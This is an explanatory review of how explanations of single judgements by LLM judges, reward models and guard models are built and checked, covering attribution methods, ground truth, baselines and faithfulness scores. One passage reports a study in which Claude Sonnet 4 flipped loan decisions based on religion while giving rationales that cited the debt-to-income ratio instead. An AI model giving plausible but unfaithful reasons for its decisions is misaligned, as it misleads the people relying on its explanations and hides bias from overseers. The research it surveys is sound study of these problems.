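# Evaluating explanations of individual AI model judgements: known-answer tests and benchmarks

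## What it means to explain a single judgement, and to check the explanation

An automated evaluator is an AI model that judges text or the outputs of other models. A judgement is its output on one case, such as a mark for an essay, a label on a message, or a choice between two answers. Three kinds of automated evaluator are widely used.

An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to score or compare answers. For example, a teacher makes one by pasting an essay and a marking scheme into a chatbot and asking for a mark out of ten. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) describes LLM judges as a viable alternative to human evaluation for basic quality and security checks. However, according to related work reviewed in *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026), LLM judges can favour an answer for its position or length, and they tend to mark more leniently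 than human examiners.

A reward model scores an answer to estimate how much people would like it, and developers use the scores to train other models. For example, it might give a pancake recipe 2.3 if it includes quantities and 0.4 if it doesn't. Training then makes the chatbot more likely to write replies like the higher-scoring one. A guard model labels prompts or answers as harmful or harmless. It has to allow a programmer's question about how to kill a process on a computer, but block a question about how to kill a neighbour.

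Much of what researchers know about explaining judgements comes from studying other kinds of models, such as those that approve loans, screen job applicants or sort photographs, but the same vocabulary applies here.

Bias is one reason to want an explanation. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) had several language models decide which candidates to interview. The models treated racial and gender groups nearly alike when given bare résumés and told not to discriminate. When they added realistic detail, such as a description of the company's culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10%, interview rates differed by up to 12%, favouring Black over white candidates and women over men. The models still gave neutral-sounding reasons. An applicant who sees only one decision can't detect such a gap, because it shows up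 only across many cases. Courts are now hearing complaints of this kind. The software company Workday must face claims that its AI tools unlawfully screened out applicants, as Claims Journal reported in *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026).

A person may also want to contest a decision. An Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment had found the customer's credit standing too low. In *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the customer was entitled to learn which personal data the assessment had used and how, in a form that would let the customer challenge it. Handing over the algorithm would not be enough. The Court suggested telling people how far a change in their data would have changed the result. Researchers use the term "counterfactual"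 for an input altered in this way to see whether and how the judgement changes.

Developers want explanations for debugging. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) cites a case in which explanation methods helped researchers find that a watermark in the images revealed the label.

All of these people are asking for a local explanation, an account of why the model gave one particular judgement. A global explanation describes how the model judges across many cases. Haufe and colleagues use the example of a network that predicts whether patients in critical care will survive. A global method gives age a single importance score for the whole model, while a local method gives it a separate score for each patient. The most common local explanation is a feature attribution, which gives each part of the input (a word, a patch of an image, a column in a table) a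 number for its contribution to the output. Language models can also write a rationale, which states reasons for their own judgement in plain words.

### Faithfulness, plausibility and fidelity

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what drove the model's judgement. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to a person, whether or not it is faithful. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) criticises researchers for often conflating the two, and gives an example of how this could do harm. A judge in a criminal court reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and assumes the explanation describes the model's reasoning. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

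A model can give a convincing explanation that is false. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, gave the language model Claude Sonnet 4 two versions of a loan application that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion, and the model rejected one and approved the other. In its rationale for the rejection, it treated the applicant's debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern. In its rationale for the approval, it said that good creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. Either rationale would satisfy a loan officer who saw it alone, but the ratio was identical in both versions, so it cannot explain the different decisions. A single flipped decision might be an accident, but over 2,500 applications the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. It cited religion as a reason in only 12.4% of the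 responses where the decision flipped, so a reader would not find this small effect from the rationales alone.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people's ratings of explanations cannot measure faithfulness, because anyone who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's workings would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They extend this argument to tests of whether explanations help people do a task. For example, a system could highlight random content words whenever the model is correct and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though none of the highlights accurately described what the model had done.

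That argument shows that an explanation's plausibility and faithfulness can differ, but how often they do has to be measured. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) reports a positive correlation between the two on two datasets, with the language model GPT-4o rating plausibility. The sample was small, and the paper urges caution. Even a well-supported correlation across models would be of little help in deciding whether to believe the explanation of a single judgement.

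A faithful explanation does not have to contain a good argument. The researcher Oana-Maria Camburu, whose definition *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes, distinguishes how accurately an explanation describes the model's decision-making from whether it gives the correct reasoning for the task. If an LLM judge preferred an essay because it was longer, a faithful explanation gives length as the reason, even if that is a bad reason.

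Many writers use "fidelity" as a synonym for faithfulness, but here it means only how often a simpler description of a model matches the model's decisions. Suppose that in a collection of chatbot answers, the longer ones are always politer too. "It picks the longer answer" and "it picks the politer answer" will then match an LLM judge's choices equally often, but at least one of them may be quite wrong about what the judge responds to. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, make the general complaint that explanations with similar fidelity can give inconsistent accounts of the same model.

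Any explanation short enough to read leaves something out, so perfect faithfulness is probably unattainable. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that researchers should measure how faithful a method is, and for which models, tasks and inputs, instead of labelling it faithful or unfaithful.

### Two meanings of "ground truth"

Measuring how faithful an explanation is requires something to compare it with, which researchers call the ground truth. They use this term for two different things.

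Suppose a developer trains a classifier to tell dogs from birds, using photographs in which every dog stands on grass and every bird has the sky behind it. The classifier learns to use the background. When given a photograph of a dog on a hilltop against the sky, it labels it "bird", and an attribution method highlights the sky. This explanation is right if ground truth means the features the model used, but wrong if it means the features that determine the correct label, which are those of the dog. Highlighting the dog would look better to most viewers but would hide the classifier's reliance on the background.

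Miró-Nicolau and colleagues distinguish the two meanings explicitly and adopt the second, under which an explanation should describe how the model reached its output even if the model relied on a spurious correlation. Other work has mixed the two. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) criticises an earlier test on dogs and birds. The test's designers had matched each background to a label, found that their model scored well on backgrounds alone, and concluded that a correct attribution should fall entirely on the background. That does not follow, because a model that can succeed on the background alone may still be using the animal as well. The paper instead reassigns labels in the training data so that the model cannot reach high accuracy without the intended feature. Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *XAI-Units*, raise a similar worry about benchmarks that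 calculate the right attributions from the way the data were generated, since an imperfect trained model may not follow the same rule.

The meaning a person needs depends on their purpose. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), Chen, Janizek and colleagues compared two versions of a popular attribution method. One credits only features in the model's formula; the other also spreads credit to features correlated with them. The researchers trained a model to predict death within five years and left body mass index out of its inputs. The first version gave body mass index zero importance. The second gave it some importance because it correlates with features the model did use, such as waist size.

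Chen and colleagues then tested both versions. For people refused a loan, they took the features that each version ranked highest and reset them to average values, one after another. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with the version that stays true to the model, which is what an applicant to that particular bank would want. In a second experiment, they simulated patients' responses to a drug, driven by 40 genes out of 1,000, and compared how many of those 40 each version ranked near the top. The version that spreads credit did better, which suits a biologist, who uses the model only to find the genes.

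Haufe and colleagues go further, arguing that being true to the model is not enough for most uses of explanations. Their simplest example has a target *y* and two features, *x*₁ = *y* − *x*₂ and *x*₂, where *x*₂ is unrelated to *y*. The best model is *x*₁ + *x*₂, which recovers *y* exactly. It puts full weight on *x*₂ only to cancel the disturbance that *x*₂ causes in *x*₁. In medicine, a model might use a patient's age to correct a blood-pressure reading, even if age is unrelated to the disease. A doctor who saw "age" highlighted could easily conclude that the two are related. In hiring, a weight on sex could mean that the model exploits sex or that it is removing the influence of sex from some other measurement.

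The objection is sound, but it applies mainly to what people infer from an attribution. We can still determine whether a score changes when someone edits one part of the input and leaves the rest alone. In Haufe's example, raising *x*₂ by one raises the output by one. Someone auditing an automated evaluator usually needs to know first how the score responds to such edits, because they are checking the evaluator itself.

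### The disagreement problem

Different explanation methods often disagree about the same prediction, which is a problem for users who have no ground truth to check them against. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work. Nearly all ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had seen the methods conflict. One recalled a refused loan where one explanation showed the applicant's bankruptcy counting towards the refusal and another showed it counting against it.

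The researchers went on to measure the conflict. One of their scores, feature agreement, takes the *k* most important features according to each of two methods and reports the share they have in common:

feature agreement = |top-*k*(A) ∩ top-*k*(B)| / *k*

A stricter score, rank agreement, counts a feature only if it has the same position in both lists. On a model that sorts news sentences by topic, most pairs among six attribution methods had a rank agreement below 0.1 for their top 11 words. Two of the methods, LIME and KernelSHAP, had a feature agreement of about 0.95 on photographs divided into regions. But automated evaluators mostly read text, and some of the study's most severe disagreement was on text.

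In a separate online study, Krishna and colleagues showed people pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. About a third of the reasons people gave concerned the method's theory or how recently it had appeared. Another third were that one explanation fit the participant's intuition better, which amounts to choosing by plausibility. The study's headline figure, that 86% of practitioners had only personal rules of thumb or no way at all to resolve disagreements in their own work, is based on 14 people, so the exact percentage means little.

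When two methods that answer the same question contradict each other, at least one is wrong, but the contradiction does not show which. Agreement does not show that they are right, since both can make the same error. Numerical scores calculated without a known right answer can also mislead. In one experiment in *AttributionLab* (2023), a method ranked first on two such scores but seventh of eight when tested against an answer the designers had built in.

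Some researchers therefore test explanations against known answers, cases where they have established the true reason for a judgement independently of the explanation under test. Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, point out that one prediction can have many competing explanations, and instead propose a measure that needs no ideal explanation to compare against. Haufe and colleagues favour known answers but concede that artificial cases never cover everything a real setting contains, so these cases can show that a method is bad more reliably than they can show that it is good.

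There are five ways to obtain a known answer:

- Researchers can build it in, by writing a model by hand so that its formula fixes what each input contributes.
- They can measure it by intervention, removing or altering one part of the input and recording how far the model's output moves.
- They can plant it by training, with data arranged so that the model has to pick up a chosen preference or flaw.
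- They can inject a cue that ought to be irrelevant, such as the sentence about religion in the loan application, and see whether the judgement changes and whether the stated reasons mention it.
- They can have people mark the parts of the input that justify the correct answer, which gives ground truth in the first meaning and leaves open what the model used.

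## How explanations of single judgements are built

Even when someone writes a model by hand, its formula doesn't fully determine what each part of the input contributed, because explanation methods define "contribution" in different ways.

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether reading in dim light damages the eyes, and the chatbot answers: "No, reading in dim light does not damage your eyes, according to Dr Patel, an eye surgeon." An LLM judge scores the answer with the formula

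*f* = 2*a* + 3*bc*

Here *a* is 1 if the answer is correct, *b* is 1 if it cites a source, and *c* is 1 if it labels the source an expert. Otherwise each is 0. A correct answer gets two points, and citing a source adds three more only if the answer labels the source an expert. The answer about dim light has all three features, so it scores 5. The baseline, the reference input that represents the absence of the features, is a blank answer with *a* = *b* = *c* = 0, which scores 0. An attribution of (2, 3, 3) assigns 2 to correctness, 3 to the source and 3 to the expert label.

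### Removing one feature at a time

The simplest method is ablation. It removes one feature, runs the model again and records how far the output falls:

attribution of *i* = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* without *i*)

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues define a feature's importance by ablation, as the drop in score when that feature is removed. Take an answer that scores 5 and has three features: correctness, a source and an expert label. If the answer were wrong but otherwise the same, it would score 3, so correctness gets 2. Without the source it would score 2, so the source gets 3, and the same goes for the expert label. These values add up to 8 rather than 5 because the source and the label add three points only when both are present, and ablation assigns all three points to each.

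Ablation can also fail to credit any of the parts that earned a score. Suppose a judge gives one point to any answer that cites at least one study, and an answer cites two. Deleting either study alone doesn't change the score, so both get zero credit. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, call this problem saturation and illustrate it with a small network that behaves the same way.

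The reverse procedure starts from the blank answer and adds one feature. Correctness alone earns 2 points, but a source and an expert label earn nothing without each other. The result is (2, 0, 0).

Both procedures need only the model's outputs and about one run per feature. Many other methods elaborate on the same idea. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) showed that 26 existing methods all work by simulating the removal of features. They differ in how they remove a feature, which output they explain and how they combine the results.

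### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". It removes features in many combinations and fits a simple model to the results. For a text, it works as follows:

1. Make many copies of the text, each with a random selection of words missing.
2. Run the model on every copy and record its output.
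3. Give each copy *z* a weight that falls with its distance *D* from the original *x*: π(*z*) = exp(−*D*(*x*, *z*)² / σ²). The setting σ controls how quickly the weight falls.
4. Fit a linear model *g* that predicts the outputs from which words are present, using only as many words as a person can take in. The fit minimises Σ π(*z*) (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*))², and the coefficients of *g* are the attribution.

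The dim-light answer has three features, so there are eight possible copies. If all eight have equal weight, the best linear fit is −0.75 + 2*a* + 1.5*b* + 1.5*c*. This gives an attribution of (2, 1.5, 1.5), though the fitted model predicts 4.25 for the original answer instead of 5. If the weights fall so steeply that only the original and the copies missing one feature have much influence on the fit, the coefficients approach (2, 3, 3), the same values that ablation gives. The choice of σ can therefore change LIME's attribution even when the judge stays the same.

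LIME uses only the model's outputs, but each explanation requires many of them. Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 altered copies of the input per explanation, which took under three seconds for a simple classifier on a laptop but would be slow and expensive for a large language model. Because LIME samples these copies at random, two runs can give different explanations. Ribeiro and colleagues describe LIME as fairly robust to this noise, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argues that the uncertainty in its explanations is too large to overlook.

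LIME can still expose a bad model. One of Ribeiro and colleagues' classifiers distinguished posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on new examples. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which are unrelated to either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. But LIME can't find a rule that its features can't express. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia photographs "retro". No single patch of the image is responsible for the label, so hiding patches won't reveal the rule. An LLM judge that responds to the overall tone of an essay could pose the same problem.

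### Shapley values and KernelSHAP

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a group's earnings among its members. For a model, they are defined by adding the features to the blank answer one by one, in every possible order. A feature's Shapley value is its share of the credit for the score: the average rise when it is added, taken over all the orders.

Correctness adds 2 whenever it enters. The source adds 3 if the expert label is already there and 0 if it isn't. The label comes before the source in half of the orders, so the source gets 1.5 on average, and so does the label. The result is (2, 1.5, 1.5), which adds up to 5. In general, for *n* features,

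φ*ᵢ* = Σ [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)]

The sum runs over every set *S* of features that leaves out *i*, and *v*(*S*) is the model's output when only the features in *S* are present. The fraction with factorials is the share of feature orderings in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built the popular method SHAP on this formula. They argued that only Shapley values have three desirable properties:

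- **Local accuracy:** the attributions and the baseline output add up to the model's output.
- **Missingness:** a feature absent from the input gets zero.
- **Consistency:** if a model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before in every combination, its attribution doesn't fall.

The argument has a gap because adding the features in one fixed order also satisfies all three requirements, as Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) pointed out in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*. In the example, adding correctness, then the source, then the label gives (2, 0, 3). A further requirement, symmetry, is needed to rule this out. It gives equal credit to features with interchangeable roles.

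Exact Shapley values need the output for every combination of features. An answer with 20 sentences has more than a million combinations, and the number doubles with each extra sentence. Lundberg and Lee's KernelSHAP estimates the values with a regression like LIME's, but with the weight of each combination fixed by a formula:

weight of *S* = (*n* − 1) / [C(*n*, |*S*|) × |*S*| × (*n* − |*S*|)]

C(*n*, |*S*|) is the number of combinations of that size. The weight is infinite for the blank answer and the full one, so the fitted model must match both scores exactly. With three features, the other six combinations each have a weight of 1/3. The regression gives (2, 1.5, 1.5) again, but this time it predicts exactly 5 for the full answer. For longer inputs, KernelSHAP runs the model on only a sample of the combinations, as *Prediction via Shapley Value Regression* (2025) describes. Like LIME,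 it needs only the model's outputs.

### Gradients

Anyone who can send text to an LLM judge and read its scores can use the methods above. Gradient methods require access to the model's internals, because they calculate how fast the output changes as each input changes very slightly. Words can't vary smoothly in this way, so researchers apply these methods to embeddings, the lists of numbers into which a language model converts words.

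If *a*, *b* and *c* can take fractional values, the gradient of the score is (2, 3*c*, 3*b*), which is (2, 3, 3) for the dim-light answer. A common variant, gradient times input, multiplies each of these by the feature's own value:

attribution of *i* = *xᵢ* × ∂*f*/∂*xᵢ*

All three features equal 1, so the result is the same.

A gradient measures only how the output responds to tiny changes in the input, so it can miss an input's contribution when the output has levelled off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example *f*(*x*) = 1 − ReLU(1 − *x*), where ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. The output rises from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 1, and stays at 1 after that. At *x* = 2 the gradient is 0, so *x* gets no credit, even though the output would be 0 if *x* were 0.

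Another flaw of gradient times input is that it assigns zero importance to every feature whose value is zero. Lee and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts heart disease. A heart rate of 0 would strongly affect the prediction, but this method would always assign it zero importance.

### Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT

Sundararajan and colleagues' own method, integrated gradients, deals with levelling off by following the whole route from the baseline *x*′ to the input *x*. It moves along a straight line, averages the gradient on the way, and multiplies the average by the distance the feature has travelled:

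IG*ᵢ* = (*xᵢ* − *x*′*ᵢ*) × ∫₀¹ ∂*f*(*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′))/∂*xᵢ* dα

For the dim-light answer, all three features rise together from 0 to 1, so *a* = *b* = *c* = α along the route. The gradient for correctness is always 2, and the gradient for the source is 3α, which averages 1.5. The resulting attributions are (2, 1.5, 1.5). In general, the attributions add up to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline. In practice, a computer sums the gradients at separate points along the route, and Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points were usually enough to come within 5% of the exact value.

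Integrated gradients and Shapley values agree here because the formula only multiplies and adds distinct features. They can differ on other formulas. Sundararajan and Najmi compare them on (*x*₁ + *x*₂)³ with *x*₁ = 5, *x*₂ = 1 and a baseline of zero. Integrated gradients splits the output of 216 into 180 and 36, the same 5 to 1 ratio as the inputs, while Shapley values split it into 170 and 46. Each method has mathematical arguments in its favour, but proofs that a method is the only one with certain properties need care. Other researchers had found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims for integrated gradients, as Lundstrom and Razaviyayn note in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), which proves uniqueness from four different sets of assumptions.

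DeepLIFT, the method of Shrikumar and colleagues, also compares the input with a baseline, but does so inside the network. It runs the network on both, records how much each neuron's activity differs, and passes credit backwards from the output, layer by layer. At every neuron, the contributions of its inputs have to add up to the change in its activity. When a neuron applies a function such as ReLU, DeepLIFT's basic "Rescale" rule multiplies the credit by

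*m* = change in the neuron's output / change in the neuron's input

This ratio takes the place of the gradient. It can be positive even where the gradient is zero.

A network can calculate *bc* as ReLU(*b* + *c* − 1), since *b* and *c* are always 0 or 1. From the blank answer to the full one, this neuron's input rises from −1 to 1 and its output from 0 to 1, so *m* = 1/2. The source and the label each get half of the three points, and the result is again (2, 1.5, 1.5). But a network could also calculate *bc* as *b* − ReLU(*b* − *c*). Every possible answer would get the same score, but the Rescale rule would give all three points to either the source or the label. A more elaborate rule, RevealCancel, treats positive and negative changes separately and restores the equal split.

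These two networks would give different outputs for fractional inputs, but Sundararajan and colleagues constructed a pair that give the same output for every input and still get different attributions from DeepLIFT. They regard this as a serious weakness. It certainly is for someone who wants to know how a judge responds to answers, because two networks with the same outputs respond identically, however they are built. A researcher who studies how a network does its calculations might mind less.

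DeepLIFT also shows why the choice of which output to explain matters. Many classifiers add up evidence into a raw score and then convert it to a probability. In an example from Shrikumar and colleagues, the probability is 0.5 with no evidence. One piece of evidence that adds 50 to the raw score raises the probability almost to 1 and gets a contribution of 0.5. Two pieces that add 100 each also raise it almost to 1, but each gets a contribution of only 0.25. Someone comparing two prompts that a guard model had blocked could conclude that the stronger evidence mattered less. Shrikumar and colleagues therefore suggest explaining the raw score in such cases.

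### Why one formula has several attributions

The methods give these results for the dim-light answer:

| Method | What it measures | Correct | Source | Expert label | Sum | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation | The loss if this feature alone went missing | 2 | 3 | 3 | 8 | Outputs |
| Adding to the baseline | The gain if this feature alone were present | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | Outputs |
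| LIME | The slope of a linear fit to altered copies | 2 | 1.5 to 3 | 1.5 to 3 | 5 to 8 | Outputs |
| Shapley values, KernelSHAP | The average gain over all orders of adding features | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 5 | Outputs |
| Gradient, gradient times input | The effect of a very small change | 2 | 3 | 3 | 8 | Internals |
| Integrated gradients | The average gradient on the way from the baseline | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 5 | Internals |
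| DeepLIFT (with ReLU(*b* + *c* − 1)) | The change from the baseline, passed back through the network | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 5 | Internals |

All of these results are correct, but they answer different questions. The 3 from ablation is the number of points the answer would lose without its source. Dividing the five points into shares requires a method whose results add up to 5. The 0 shows that citing a source is not enough to earn points. Even a fully understood model has no single correct attribution until someone specifies the question.

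This affects anyone who designs a known-answer test. Lee and colleagues built neural networks by hand and still had to decide what the right attributions were. For some networks they removed one feature at a time. For others they removed two interacting features in a fixed order, which could give (2, 3, 0) in the dim-light example. For simple logical rules they split the credit equally. A test that adopts one of these rules will mark down a method that correctly follows another. However, a method that gave no credit to correctness, or gave some to the length of the answer, would be wrong about this judge whichever question it was meant to answer.

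### The choice of baseline

The blank answer is only one possible baseline. Here are the Shapley values for the dim-light answer with three different ones:

- **A blank answer:** (2, 1.5, 1.5).
- **"Yes, reading in dim light damages your eyes, according to my neighbour":** (2, 0, 3). Both answers cite a source, so the source gets no credit, and the expert label gets all three points.
- **"No, reading in dim light does not damage your eyes, according to my neighbour":** (0, 0, 3). Both answers are correct and cite a source. The baseline already scores 2, so there are only three points to explain.

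Each baseline gives a different comparison. When an LLM judge has chosen between two answers, the losing answer is often a natural baseline, because people want to know why the other one won. For loan decisions, Sundararajan and Najmi similarly suggest a baseline with the same age as the applicant, so that age gets no credit and the explanation covers only things the applicant could change.

Zero is a popular baseline, but its meaning can depend on an arbitrary choice of coding. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) describes a linear model in which a person's sex gets an attribution of 0 or −10, depending on which sex is coded as 0. The dim-light judge has the same problem. Suppose we replace *c* with a feature that is 1 when the source is *not* an expert. The formula becomes 2*a* + 3*b*(1 − *c*), and the judge behaves as before.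 But the answer now has *c* = 0, the same as an all-zero baseline, so the expert label gets nothing and the source gets all three points.

Text has no obvious baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues use an all-zero embedding, which doesn't correspond to any word. They report that it works well and suggest that this is because training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings. Lee and colleagues preferred a blank space, which they considered more natural. With either baseline, the path that integrated gradients follows to a word passes through points that don't correspond to any word.

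Removing words can also produce text that the model would rarely receive. Deleting "Dr Patel" from the dim-light answer leaves "according to, an eye surgeon". The broken grammar does not affect the formula, but a real LLM judge might mark the answer down for it, and the attribution would mix that penalty with the value of the source. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues warn that removing features from natural data can create such artefacts, which is one reason they use artificial data.

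Researchers often average over many baselines. If half of the baselines are blank answers and half are the correct answer that cites a neighbour, the attribution becomes (1, 0.75, 2.25). *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) lists three common ways to fill in the absent features: drawing values at random from the data, drawing them from cases that match the remaining features, or following a causal model of how the features affect one another. Drawing from matching cases keeps the altered inputs realistic, but it can give credit to features the model doesn't use, as happened with body mass index in the model that predicted deaths.

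### Counterfactuals, concepts and rationales

Attributions divide up a score, whereas counterfactuals show what would have changed the judgement. Suppose the judge accepts only answers that score at least 4, so it rejects the correct answer "No, it doesn't", which scores 2. An attribution would credit both points to correctness, which is accurate but doesn't help someone who wants the answer accepted. A counterfactual would show that citing an expert raises the score to 5, while citing anyone else leaves it at 2.

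Finding a counterfactual requires only the model's outputs and some way of producing altered inputs, such as a second language model that rewrites the text. There may be several counterfactuals. The original dim-light answer would score below 4 if it lost any one of its three features, and the method doesn't determine which of these to report. It is also hard to change one feature of a text without changing others. Adding an expert makes an answer longer and more formal, and a real judge might respond to either change. Contrastive explanations of reward models use the same approach, comparing a response with rewritten versions of it.

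Concept-based explanations describe a judgement in terms of properties that a person would name, such as the features *a*, *b* and *c*. An attribution method applied directly to the dim-light answer would instead give numbers to "according", "Patel" and "surgeon", and a reader would have to guess that expertise affects the judge's scores. One way to test a concept such as expertise is to label many answers by how much of it they show, or rewrite them to vary it, and see how the scores change. Another, which requires access to the model's internals, is to find a pattern of activity that distinguishes answers with the concept from answers without it, then strengthen or weaken that pattern and see how the output changes. Both approaches depend on someone having thought of the right concepts, or on a method that can propose them. Some concept-based explanations, such as BECAUSE-DESPITE explanations,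 also separate the concepts that favoured a judgement from those that counted against it.

A rationale is the easiest explanation to get, since a user only has to ask the LLM judge for its reasons. For the dim-light answer, the judge might write, "The answer is correct and cites a qualified expert." This mentions all three features but doesn't show that a source without the label would have added nothing to the score. If the model gives the score first, its reasons can't have influenced the score. Reasons written first become part of the text from which the model produces the score, so they may well affect it, but other things can too, and models often leave those out of their rationales.

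## Scores that need no known answer, and what theory proves about them

Most people who want to explain a model's judgement don't know the true reason for it, so they can't check the explanation against a known answer. Researchers have therefore devised scores that need only the model and the explanation. Most involve altering the parts of the input that the explanation ranks as important and recording how the model's output changes.

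### Deletion and insertion

*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) proposed two scores for explanations of image classifiers. Deletion removes pixels from a photograph, starting with those the explanation ranks highest, and plots the probability the model gives its original label. If the ranking is right, the probability should fall quickly, so a smaller area under the curve is better. Insertion starts from a heavily blurred copy and restores the pixels in the same order. The probability should then rise quickly, so a larger area is better. Neither score relies on regions marked by people, so neither penalises an explanation for correctly highlighting a background the model uses.

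The dim-light judge, which scores answers by 2*a* + 3*bc* for correctness (*a*), a source (*b*) and an expert label (*c*), shows how the scores work. The Shapley values for the five-point answer are (2, 1.5, 1.5), so deletion removes correctness first and the score falls from 5 to 3. Removing the source takes away the other three points, and removing the label changes nothing. The curve passes through 5, 3, 0 and 0, and its average height is (4 + 1.5 + 0) / 3 = 1.83. Here are the results for three attributions, with ties broken in favour of the source:

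| Attribution | Order | Scores during deletion | Deletion area (lower is better) | Scores during insertion | Insertion area (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1.5, 1.5), Shapley values | Correct, source, label | 5, 3, 0, 0 | 1.83 | 0, 2, 2, 5 | 2.17 |
| (2, 3, 3), ablation | Source, label, correct | 5, 2, 2, 0 | 2.17 | 0, 0, 3, 5 | 1.83 |
| (2, 3, 0), removing the source before the label | Source, correct, label | 5, 2, 0, 0 | 1.50 | 0, 0, 2, 5 | 1.50 |

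The attribution (2, 3, 0) comes first on deletion and last on insertion. All three attributions correctly answer different questions about the same formula, so the differences in score don't reveal an error. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026), which introduces a method that optimises these areas directly, subtracts the deletion area from the insertion area. The Shapley values would then come first, with 0.33. But the curves depend only on the order of the features, so (200, 1, 0.5) would get the same scores as (2, 1.5, 1.5).

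The same procedure works on text. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) removes 5% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time and plots how likely the model's answer is to flip. With a good explanation, flips should become common quickly, so a larger deletion area is better in this version. Readers comparing published deletion scores need to know which version each paper uses.

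### Infidelity and sensitivity

Infidelity tests the sizes of the attributions as well as their order. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, define it as

infidelity = E[(*I* · φ − (*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* − *I*)))²]

Here φ is the attribution and *I* is a change to the input, drawn at random from the changes the tester considers meaningful. *I* · φ multiplies each feature's change by its attribution and adds up the results, which gives the fall in output that the attribution predicts. The score is the average squared difference between this predicted fall and the actual one, so lower is better.

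Suppose the tester removes one feature at a time from the five-point answer. Ablation's (2, 3, 3) predicts every fall exactly and has an infidelity of 0. The Shapley values predict a fall of 1.5 for the source and for the label, but each removal lowers the score by 3, so their infidelity is (0 + 2.25 + 2.25) / 3 = 1.5. If the tester instead removes all three features at once, the Shapley values correctly predict a fall of 5 and have an infidelity of 0, while ablation predicts a fall of 8 and has an infidelity of 9.

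Yeh and colleagues proved that many popular methods are each optimal on infidelity for some choice of changes to the input. Ablation is optimal for removing single features, the gradient for tiny changes, and Shapley values for a particular weighting of feature combinations. Infidelity therefore can't show which of these methods is best in general. It can show how well an attribution predicts the effects of the changes the tester cares about, if the tester specifies them.

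Yeh and colleagues' other score, max-sensitivity, is the largest change in the explanation when the input changes slightly:

max-sensitivity = max ‖φ(*y*) − φ(*x*)‖, over all inputs *y* within a distance *r* of *x*

A low value is meant to be good because people may distrust a method that explains nearly identical cases very differently. But a method that returned the same attribution for every input would get a perfect 0, as Yeh and colleagues acknowledge. A faithful explanation can also have a high value. If a judge fails every essay under 500 words, the explanation should change abruptly between 499 and 500 words.

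Max-sensitivity is therefore useful only alongside a measure of faithfulness. Yeh and colleagues found that moderate averaging of an explanation over nearby inputs usually improved both of their scores. Lee and colleagues regard the two scores as only a rough indication of how methods compare.

### Inputs unlike anything the model has seen

The main fault of deletion, insertion and many forms of infidelity is that they run the model on damaged inputs. If the output falls, the model may have lost evidence it was using, or it may be reacting to the damage. Petsiuk and colleagues noted that if the first pixels restored to a plain canvas happen to form an oval, a classifier may confidently label the image "balloon". Deleting words can similarly distort an LLM judge's score by breaking the grammar.

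Testers can fill the gaps with a baseline of black, grey, noise or a blur. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) calculated deletion scores for more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 photographs. The ranking of the methods changed greatly with the baseline, so a researcher could pick a baseline that made a favoured method look good.

They also proved that the problem arises even for linear models. Setting a feature to zero changes the output by the feature's weight times its value, so methods that rank features by this product, such as gradient times input and integrated gradients, get the best possible deletion score. Adding random noise to a feature instead changes the output by the weight times the noise, regardless of the feature's value, so the best methods for the same model are those that use only the weight, such as the plain gradient.

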